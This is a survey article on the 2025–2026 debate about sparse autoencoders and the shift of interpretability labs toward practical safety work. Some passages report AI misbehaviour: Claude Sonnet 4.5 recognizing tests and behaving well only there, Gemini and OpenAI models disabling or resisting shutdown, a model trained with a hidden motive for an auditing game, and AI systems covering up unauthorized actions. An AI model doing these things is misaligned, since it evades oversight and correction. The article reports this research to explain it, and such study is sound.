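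One commenter suggested that the field could have taken simple baselines seriously earlier. The commenter had taken part in a 2023 research programme where participants found that difference in means worked very well for both classifying and steering. They had not compared it with SAEs, which were just emerging, and their results appeared only in a forum post and as a figure in a paper on representation engineering. AxBench reported in January 2025 that difference in means outperformed SAEs.

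### Confidence at Anthropic

The day after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic published two papers that built on the kind of method the DeepMind team had just called overvalued. The research must have been finished by then, so the papers cannot have been a reply, but they show that another leading group was still pursuing this kind of method. The two laboratories were not completely divided, since Callum McDougall co-authored both the DeepMind post and Anthropic's methods paper.

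In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to follow the steps by which a model reaches an answer. They used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to imitate what part of a layer does. In their version, a latent reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to every later layer. This let them build a replacement model, in which latents replace the original model's neurons.

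The replacement was only a rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest version for a small 18-layer model on words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and the two models agreed on the most likely next word in half of the cases. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore added the replacement's errors back in and held the attention weights fixed, which made its output match the original exactly. They then calculated how strongly each latent influenced the others and drew the result as a graph. Removing the less important parts shrank the graph to about a tenth of its size but lost 20% of the behaviour it explained.

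The graph may not be a faithful explanation even when its output matches exactly, because the original model might reach the same answer another way. The researchers tested this by changing latents and checking whether the model responded as the graph predicted. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced the latents for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. They had also expected to show that the model did not plan its rhymes, but found that it chose "rabbit" before writing the line that ended with it. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

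These results support the idea that latents can reveal how a model produces some answers, an idea the DeepMind experiment had not tested. They do not show that latents beat simpler methods at a practical task. Anthropic acknowledged that other methods could often analyse the same problems, that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that understanding each graph took a few hours. It called interpretability one of its "highest-risk, highest-reward investments". The press emphasized the reward, as in Kahn's *Fortune* report, *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (2025). At the end of May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for using the method on openly available models.

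The strongest statement of confidence came in April, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He hoped for an "MRI for AI" that could reliably diagnose problems in advanced models, and would "bet strongly" that it would exist within five to ten years. He wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field. Unlike the DeepMind team, he described SAEs as a breakthrough that had enabled the work on circuits.

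Some of Amodei's evidence was weaker than it sounded. He wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but only about 12 million of the latents in its largest SAE were working. He also cited the exercise in which several teams had found a model's hidden goal, some of them making good use of interpretability tools. Marks had pointed out a few weeks earlier that searching the training data was a good alternative in that exercise. Amodei acknowledged a remaining gap between scientific progress and practical value. His optimism rested mainly on the new circuit results and the tests of models with planted problems, so it is evidence of confidence in interpretability as a whole more than in SAEs as a finished method.

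## The argument over sparse autoencoders since the announcement

Researchers kept arguing about whether SAEs work after Google DeepMind's announcement. Some argued that SAEs deserved even more doubt, because even the standard scores overstated how well they worked. Others thought the retreat from SAEs had gone too far. In October 2026, one of the first people to argue that single neurons are hard to interpret wrote that he had misread the evidence. If he is right, networks never had much of the problem that SAEs were meant to solve.

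### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026) Anton Korznikov and five colleagues first made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated each as a feature. Each set of activations was the sum of about 20 features at varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs on this data and gave each the right number of latents and the right number to use at once, which nobody can do for a real model.

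They scored the reconstructions by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that an SAE reproduces. In the first version of the test, all the features were equally common. Three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) found almost none of the features, even though they explained about 67% of the variance, which most researchers would have considered fairly good. BatchTopK had a latent pointing in nearly the right direction for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, the TopK rule that OpenAI had used on GPT-4, found 99.9% of them.

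In the second version, the most common features were active about once in 16 examples and the rarest about once in 316,000. This range is closer to how concepts occur in text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common.

An SAE can score well despite such poor recovery. With frequencies spread this way, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all the activity. An SAE that had learned only those would explain more than half the variance, and learning a rare feature would hardly raise its score. The first version had no common features that could raise the score this way, but an SAE with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions can often roughly reconstruct the activations from the wrong directions.

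The features in this test occurred independently, unlike those in real text. Korznikov and colleagues expected more realistic data to be even harder. But TopK's success in the first version shows that recovery is possible in principle and the outcome depends a lot on how an SAE enforces sparsity.

### SAEs with random parts

To test SAEs on a real model, the team deliberately handicapped some of them. They trained three kinds of baseline on activations from Gemma 2 2B:

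- In the frozen-decoder SAE, the latents' directions were random and never changed. Only the encoder, which decides when each latent is active, learned.
- In the frozen-encoder SAE, random weights determined which inputs activated each latent. The SAE learned only the thresholds and the directions.
- In the soft-frozen SAE, the encoder learned freely but each direction had to stay within about 37° of its random starting point.

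If the standard tests measure whether an SAE has learned real concepts, a fully trained SAE should easily beat all three baselines, but it mostly did not. The interpretability test measured how accurately a language model could use a latent's description to predict when the latent was active. The best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. On probing, which classified texts using a single latent, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On editing, which tried to change one fact about something (such as the country Paris is in) without changing others (such as the language people speak there), the baseline scored 0.73 and the SAE 0.72.

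The team's explanation for the probing result was the size of the dictionary. Among 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

These comparisons used whichever baseline did best on each test. The table gives separate results for one SAE design.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
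| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE throughout. The frozen decoder came close on probing but did badly on editing. Its editing score is even worse than it looks, because it averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. In a later layer of the same model, every SAE, including the trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so a tie there means very little.

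The soft-frozen SAE is the more serious rival, but it is also the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a model with 2,304 activations per layer, almost any useful direction is nearly at right angles to a random one. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculated that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a partial match may be good enough. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 to such a direction, the editing score fell to 0.681. That is still far above 0.5, so mostly random directions do support a fair amount of editing.

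Fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 of the team's comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so training does have some benefit. But the experiment shows that good scores on these tests are poor evidence that an SAE has found a model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues described it as a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

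Other interpretability methods share this weakness with SAEs. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) pointed out that probes, input-importance scores and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to find a dead salmon responding to human emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper recommended treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives.

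### How reliable the benchmarks are

David Chanin had led the work on feature absorption and helped write SAEBench, the field's standard collection of tests. In May 2026, he examined six SAEBench measures in three ways to see whether they could distinguish a good SAE from a bad one (Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*).

First, he ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. Scores on the best measures hardly varied, but targeted probe perturbation was the least reliable. This test checks whether switching off the latents for one category, such as a profession, damages the classifier for that category more than it damages the classifiers for other categories. At one setting, the average score was 0.094, and the scores from two single runs had to differ by 0.083 before the difference could be distinguished from random variation.

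Next, he tracked SAEs through training. At some settings, the scores for targeted probe perturbation and a second measure, spurious correlation removal, fell during training. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that an untrained SAE was better than a trained one.

For the third check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, some of which could occur only alongside others. He also built a perfect SAE from the true features. The perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones on spurious correlation removal. At its usual setting, targeted probe perturbation gave scores that had practically no correlation with the SAEs' true quality. He advised researchers to stop using both measures.

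Both benchmarks came from the 2024 bias-removal study that Sam Marks had cited as his main example in favour of SAEs. Their failure does not refute that study, because in the study a person inspected the latents and chose which to switch off, while the benchmarks automate that choice.

The most reliable measure was a probing test built on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected. Even this test had trouble with small differences. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each, and only seven of 34 scores reliably separated the variants. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. On several of the remaining 27, a different variant scored best in each round of training, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have picked the best one more or less at random.

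Unreliable tests weaken favourable and unfavourable results, though not equally. Many claims that a new SAE design improves on an old one rest on small differences in these scores, and some of those differences are probably noise. Real improvements could also have gone unnoticed. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no significant difference among eight designs, and their probing test may have been too insensitive to find one. On Chanin's artificial data, a similar test gave almost every trained SAE more than 0.99 on individual features, although the average similarity between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. (That is also a less dismal picture of recovery than Korznikov and colleagues had found, on different data and with a different measure.)

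The comparison with random baselines has the same problem, because a tie is weak evidence about SAEs if the test would miss a real difference. Chanin estimated that two single runs of the one-latent probing test must differ by at least 0.035 to be distinguishable, and the trained SAE and the best baseline differed by 0.03. For interpretability, the threshold was 0.016, so the trained SAE's lead of 0.03 was probably real.

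The results behind DeepMind's decision hold up better, because they did not depend on scores of this kind. AxBench, Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study and DeepMind's own experiment all compared SAEs with other methods on the task itself. In AxBench, for example, prompting beat SAEs at steering by far more than the noise Chanin measured could explain. His audit leaves the case against SAEs as practical tools mostly intact, but it does more to weaken claims that SAEs do or do not find a model's real concepts, since nobody has a dependable measure of that. Chanin warned that even the tests that passed could be misleading on real models, and he did most of his work on one model, Gemma 2 2B.

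### Discovering concepts and acting on them

The main argument that the retreat had gone too far appeared in June 2025, three months after the announcement. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accepted the negative results but argued that they all came from one type of task. In probing, steering and unlearning, a person names a concept and the method has to detect, add or remove it. They argued that SAEs should do better when the person is trying to discover the concept.

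They gave reasons to expect SAEs to do worse than probes and prompts when the concept is already known. An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations, so a probe on the activations starts with an advantage. Prompting has an advantage in steering because developers have already trained chatbots to follow instructions, such as "mention the Golden Gate Bridge." But neither a probe nor a prompt will produce a list of concepts that nobody has thought of.

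Their best example of discovery was a study led by Rajiv Movva, who also co-wrote the position paper. The researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. Each description became a hypothesis, for example, that headlines expressing surprise attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using older methods based on topics and word counts, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

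The other main example was Anthropic's work on tracing circuits. Besides the planned rhyme, it had shown how a model adds 36 and 59. Some latents represented the last digit of the answer, and others represented problems of roughly "40 plus 50", which few people would have guessed in advance. Peng and colleagues also cited researchers who had used SAEs to compare two versions of a model and found that the larger was better at archaic spellings. Other researchers had used SAEs to study how people rate chatbot answers, and found that people often preferred toxic replies. SAEs had also been used to look for features that make proteins stable in heat. Peng and colleagues suggested looking next for symptoms in medical records that predict how patients fare, and for details of job applications that affect a model's hiring decisions.

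An SAE's errors also matter less in discovery, because researchers can test an idea without the SAE that led them to it. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that surprise attracts clicks, they can label the headlines for surprise and test the idea directly, even if the latent missed half the surprising ones. In a monitor for harmful requests, the same flaw would let half of them through.

This protects against false discoveries but not against missed ones. If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, nothing alerts the researcher. A social scientist can accept that, because ten good hypotheses are useful even if the method misses an eleventh, but someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour may care most about the one it misses.

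To see how well the distinction predicts results, the table applies it to eight cases, including some that Peng and colleagues did not discuss.

| Task | Concept known in advance? | How SAEs did |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Yes | No better than simpler probes overall |
| Steering (AxBench) | Yes | Far worse than prompting |
| Detecting harmful requests (DeepMind) | Yes | Worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts |
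| Stopping a model from writing regular expressions (Karvonen and colleagues) | Yes | Better than baselines when labels were scarce |
| Explaining clicks on headlines (Movva and colleagues) | No | Better than the alternatives tested |
| Tracing how a model plans a rhyme (Anthropic) | No | Informative, but not a contest with simpler methods |
| Finding wrong labels in a dataset (Kantamneni and colleagues) | No | Useful, but an ordinary probe also exposed many |
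| Finding a model's hidden goal (Anthropic) | No | Useful, but searching the training data was a good alternative |

The distinction predicts the failures fairly well. The regular-expression study is an exception, and Peng and colleagues acknowledged a growing number of others, including work on steering and on removing concepts from image generators. The distinction is less good at predicting when SAEs will beat other methods. SAEs were informative in all four discovery tasks but clearly outperformed the alternatives in only one. Peng and colleagues also already knew the results of the studies they were sorting, which makes these cases a weaker test than advance predictions would be.

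There is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. If researchers can name a concept, they can usually collect examples of it, and an SAE then has to compete with methods that learn from those examples. Most of those methods can't be used when nobody can name the concept. On this view, SAEs stand out at discovery because they have fewer competitors there, not because they are especially good at it. The practical advice is the same either way, but under this explanation another method that needs no labels could replace SAEs for discovery.

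Peng and colleagues also considered the objection that the most important problems involve known concepts. A company that wants to block requests for help with weapons, for example, knows what it is looking for, so their argument gives it no reason to return to SAEs.

### Whether networks need untangling

Researchers developed SAEs because they believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks mostly do not do this. The essay is labelled a "working hypothesis". Cammarata was revising his own work. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which an image model seemed to spread its representation of cars across neurons for dogs, and that circuit introduced many researchers to superposition.

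Cammarata says that nothing in the network reads the hidden car information out of the dog neurons, although researchers had assumed that later parts would. He now thinks the connections reflected ordinary generalization, and he knows of no other published circuit that shows the supposed pattern.

His strongest evidence comes from retraining that image model, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after he added improvements to network design that engineers have since made for other reasons. He kept the model's size and training data the same. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest ones stood for broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for all cars where a large one has several for particular kinds. This counts against the idea that networks fold unrelated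 concepts together when they run short of neurons, because the smallest versions should then have mixed them the most.

The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an open model, and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that about 90% of these had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In an automated project that he had started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the loosest measure.

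The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". He considers this a single job that grew, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might have called the inputs unrelated. He admits that the figure changes with the thresholds, and that he kept it partly because early readers wanted a rough number. With a loose enough definition of "related", almost any neuron could count as having one job, and a reader can't tell from the percentage how loose his definition was.

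In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published tests that rely less on such judgements. Cammarata was one of the co-authors. They studied a Qwen model with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and checked how much it could predict:

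- A language model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- When a language model guessed a neuron's strong activations from its description, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- Agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

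The first test is fairly easy. A description such as "Colorado" is enough to separate a passage about Denver from random text, even if the neuron also responds to Utah. The other two require more precise descriptions. Tigges and colleagues made a milder claim than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests. They wrote that some neurons are polysemantic, but that most have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the others.

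In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAEs do, and had used neurons to trace circuits. Two of the team had also worked on AxBench. Tigges and colleagues cited neuron studies going back to 2021. Cammarata mainly added the argument that researchers, himself included, had misread the original evidence for superposition.

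In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, a participant in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic reached a partly similar conclusion using a different method. Most earlier researchers had judged a neuron by the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap looked at what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two otherwise unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and a question about the Gospels. The program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John, and in both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once, though a neuron could still do different things on different occasions.

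The first replies to the Goodfire work asked for wider tests. On 14 November, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praised the work but asked which texts the results came from. People want interpretability mainly for when a model does something unexpected, so the post suggested testing the descriptions on nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. As a simple baseline, it also proposed checking whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt does.

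Two weeks later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported measurements on 23 open models. The Goodfire sparsity figures came from one model and left out an expert that is always active. Including that expert raised the share of active neurons the model kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. To keep the rise in loss to 2.9%, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

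This makes a full explanation of a large model's answer very long, even if every part is readable. It does not contradict the claim that most neurons have one job, because 286,000 neurons could each have a clear meaning. inneratom-ai planned to test the 90% figure separately by labelling neurons, but had not published the results by the end of November.

If Cammarata is right, researchers will have less reason to train SAEs, but they won't necessarily get better results on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without training or labels and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAEs had. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor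 discover hidden behaviours in modified models, the kind of work Peng and colleagues had recommended for SAEs.

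## How research groups moved their effort, April 2025 to December 2026

Research groups had to decide what to work on while the technical dispute continued. Google DeepMind had cut back its work on improving SAEs in March 2025. By December 2026, Anthropic had also moved away from trying to explain whole networks part by part, for reasons that partly differed from DeepMind's, but it still used SAEs.

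### Google DeepMind's "pragmatic" interpretability

On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which extended the March decision to the team's whole approach. The team had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering, which means explaining almost everything a network does in terms of its internal parts. It now worked on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and used whatever method worked best, including methods that don't look inside the model.

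The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and thought it had made "significant tactical errors" by measuring progress with sparsity and reconstruction scores. It had adopted SAEs hoping they could turn any set of activations into something interpretable. In the first six months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, roughly October 2023 to April 2024, it learned little about whether they could do this. New designs had lower reconstruction error, but the team didn't know how low the error needed to be or whether lower error made an SAE more useful.

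This is a recollection, but it fits the team's Gemma Scope release of August 2024, which relied mainly on those scores.

The team's remedy was the proxy task, an objective test on current models that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet. For example, researchers who want to catch a future model with a secret goal can train a current model to have one and ask colleagues to find it. A proxy task resembles a downstream task but can also test understanding directly, with something as simple as predicting what a change to the model's activations will do. The team warned that a proxy can mislead too. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lies without writing them.

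Google DeepMind's main example came from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests, because it had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations associated with recognizing a test and subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The subtracted direction may also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so removing it could have caused the problem instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team thought this unlikely but worth checking.

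SAEs did no better than this simple steering. The DeepMind researchers wrote that in 2024 they would "certainly have predicted" that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept such as being tested. Nanda gave a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and listed this case among those that had influenced him.

The team also investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. They didn't need to examine the model's internals. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and when they added that the shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with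 the same instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

The team changed course partly because it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and said that most existing techniques worked poorly on the important behaviours of current models. But it also wrote that more capable models had made it possible to study new questions, and it considered the promise of the new approach the strongest argument for the change. Its view of SAEs had changed little since March, though it mentioned one favourable result, in which they seemed better at detecting personal information but did worse on English text.

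Later that month, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a second public collection of SAEs and related tools, for its Gemma 3 models. The release is consistent with the March announcement, which allowed for continued use of SAEs. A large release can also come out long after the decisions behind it, so the tools a group releases are weaker evidence of its current priorities than the projects it starts.

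### Leo Gao's defence of full understanding

Within a week of the DeepMind post, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the company's work on its GPT-4 SAE in 2024, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Speaking for himself rather than his team, Gao wrote that reports of the death of ambitious interpretability "have been greatly exaggerated".

Gao had two reasons for trying to understand networks fully. One was that different explanations can predict the same behaviour, especially if a model may be scheming. He compared outside tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. His other reason was that future AI will probably differ a lot from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when it will stop working.

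Like the DeepMind team, Gao wanted measurable progress, but he wanted to measure understanding itself. In one of his tests, researchers would replace a model's real activations with ones predicted from written explanations and check whether the model still performed as well. In another, they would check whether a proposed circuit, the parts that supposedly produce a behaviour, is necessary and sufficient for it. He wrote that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of such tests. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and have little incentive to adopt stricter ones that would make their results look less impressive.

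Gao's evidence of progress was a comparison of circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how an ordinary model picks the right name to complete a sentence about two people. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out much of the network. Gao's team had since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new models it had trained with very few connections to make them easier to understand. Gao acknowledged that this difference makes the comparison harder, and guessed that researchers could extend the technique to existing models.

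Gao was defending the goal of full understanding more than SAEs. His list of promising directions includes a relative of SAEs, but the results he was most excited about came from a different method. His post shows that someone could lose interest in a method, or at least move on from it, and remain just as ambitious. It isn't evidence that SAEs had kept their supporters at OpenAI.

The most detailed objection in the replies to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* was that no human can hold a complete explanation of a large model in mind. The commenter argued that explaining one behaviour at a time doesn't avoid this problem, because a researcher would still have to rule out some hidden part of the network that makes the explanation wrong. The commenter also didn't see why Gao called his approach ambitious instead of pragmatic if he would accept explanations that are merely better than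 those from outside tests. But the commenter liked most of the research Gao had listed and thought the two of them might hardly disagree about what to do.

A supporter of Gao's approach argued that pragmatic methods are limited because using a detector's signal to correct a model also rewards the model for evading the detector. Understanding the cause of a problem would let developers fix it at the source. This commenter thought ambitious work might still succeed in time, partly because AI could do much of it, but considered a research direction promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort. The DeepMind team was planning for powerful AI that could plausibly arrive fairly soon. Much of the disagreement is about how much time researchers have, which experiments on SAEs cannot settle.

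### Objections to the DeepMind post

The DeepMind team's post asked researchers to start with a theory of how their work would help and to consider what they were best placed to do. One commenter expected this approach to steer people away from the most important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity, and gave the example of Darwin trying to predict the effects of the theory of evolution before he had thought of it. The commenter also thought too much of AI safety research had stopped trying to understand intelligence at all, but later clarified that pragmatic interpretability was only a step in that direction, not a central example of the problem.

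Another researcher replied that the great majority of progress comes from incremental work, so people who think such work can reduce the risks should usually choose it. The DeepMind team had conceded in advance that undirected research might produce more of the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagreed about how much of it the field needed. But the team thought interpretability researchers already did plenty of undirected research because they enjoyed it. It said it was hard to tell whether too many people were working on ambitious reverse-engineering.

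A third commenter thanked Nanda for announcing the change, since "most people pivot quietly", but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The commenter had left interpretability out of an earlier list of unsolved safety problems, and linked to Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay in AI Frontiers as more recent criticism. In the commenter's view, the field stuck with the approach for so long because people admired a leading researcher too much.

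The list shows that someone doubted interpretability before the SAE papers of 2023. But leaving a topic off a list is a weak prediction, with no deadline and no detail about which methods would fail or how, so it would have looked just as foresighted if interpretability had failed for a different reason.

### Anthropic's new methods and continued use of SAEs

Anthropic's effort moved more gradually. In October 2025, its *Transformer Circuits Thread* still listed an update on initialising dictionaries, the kind of technical SAE work that DeepMind had cut back. In May 2026, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported a study of predicting which features would steer a model's behaviour.

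The same month, the company introduced a different way to read activations. The method in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them in ordinary text. It uses three copies of a language model:

- The first copy, which stays unchanged, supplies the activations.
- The second receives a set of activations and writes a description of them.
- The third reads only that description and tries to reconstruct the original activations.

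Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. If the description leaves out something important, the third copy can't recover it, so the second learns to write more informative descriptions. This resembles an SAE, with a passage of text in place of the list of latents.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, just as it didn't guarantee a meaningful SAE. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being interpretable or faithful. In principle, the two trained copies could come to use wording that reconstructs the activations well but misleads a human reader. However, the researchers found that descriptions became more informative over training in three Claude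 models, and they checked their main case studies with independent methods.

They also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive, which made it put chocolate in every recipe and ask for tips, among dozens of other odd habits. An AI agent had to investigate the model and identify the single motive behind these habits. In earlier versions of this game, interpretability tools had helped mainly by leading investigators back to the suspicious training data, which was a serious weakness because a real model's motive may not come from any particular set of documents. This time the agents could succeed without the training data. They found the motive 12 to 15% of the time with the text descriptions, compared with less than 3% when they had only other interpretability tools.

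The agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts, and Anthropic called the game a toy version of the problem. But the game is a better test than most SAEs faced when researchers first presented them, because it includes a baseline and a task someone might care about. By May 2026, the researchers working on the new method included Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the critical study of SAE probes, and Samuel Marks, who had defended SAEs in the discussion of DeepMind's announcement.

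Anthropic had already used the method to examine models before release. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, the descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never mentioned this in its output. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. The low figure for real conversations suggests that the descriptions don't mention tests everywhere, but it doesn't establish that each description is correct.

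Some descriptions are wrong. One included the false claim that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but can't check a false statement about the model's reasoning in the same way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means. Arguing against DeepMind's approach in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh wrote that such a tool can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens (words or word-pieces) for each set of activations. At 300 tokens per description, reading every position in a 10,000-token conversation would take 3 million tokens.

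Anthropic kept using SAEs after it introduced the new method. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Researchers at Anthropic looked for active latents in worrying conversations and used those latents to monitor other conversations. But even a short conversation could produce thousands of latent activations, many of which concerned grammar or particular words.

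Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried to fix this by averaging a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation before training an SAE on them. If a turn has 500 tokens and 50 latents are active on each, an ordinary SAE produces 25,000 activations to look through, while the averaged version produces 50. In one example, a chatbot said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version's strongest latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

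The averaged latents gave a better overview but lost detail. A Claude model preferred them 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. Using the latents alone, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones, which often pointed to exact phrases. The test compared two kinds of SAE, so it doesn't show that either was better than having a language model read the conversation.

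By October, the team's monthly update contained no work on SAEs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improvement to the Jacobian lens, another technique for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. One short update is weak evidence, but it fits the change the team announced two months later.

### Anthropic's reasons for changing its priorities

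On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused on "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also planned to continue basic research on how models think and generalise. Like DeepMind's post a year earlier, the update described a change that had already happened.

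Several of Lindsey's reasons, listed under the heading "Interpretability is needed for present-day safety work", would apply even if SAEs had worked perfectly. Models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitored only their words could miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators of such incidents often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

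Other reasons concerned the methods. Lindsey wrote that it had proved hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while turning activations into text worked well enough to support monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models. The team did not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

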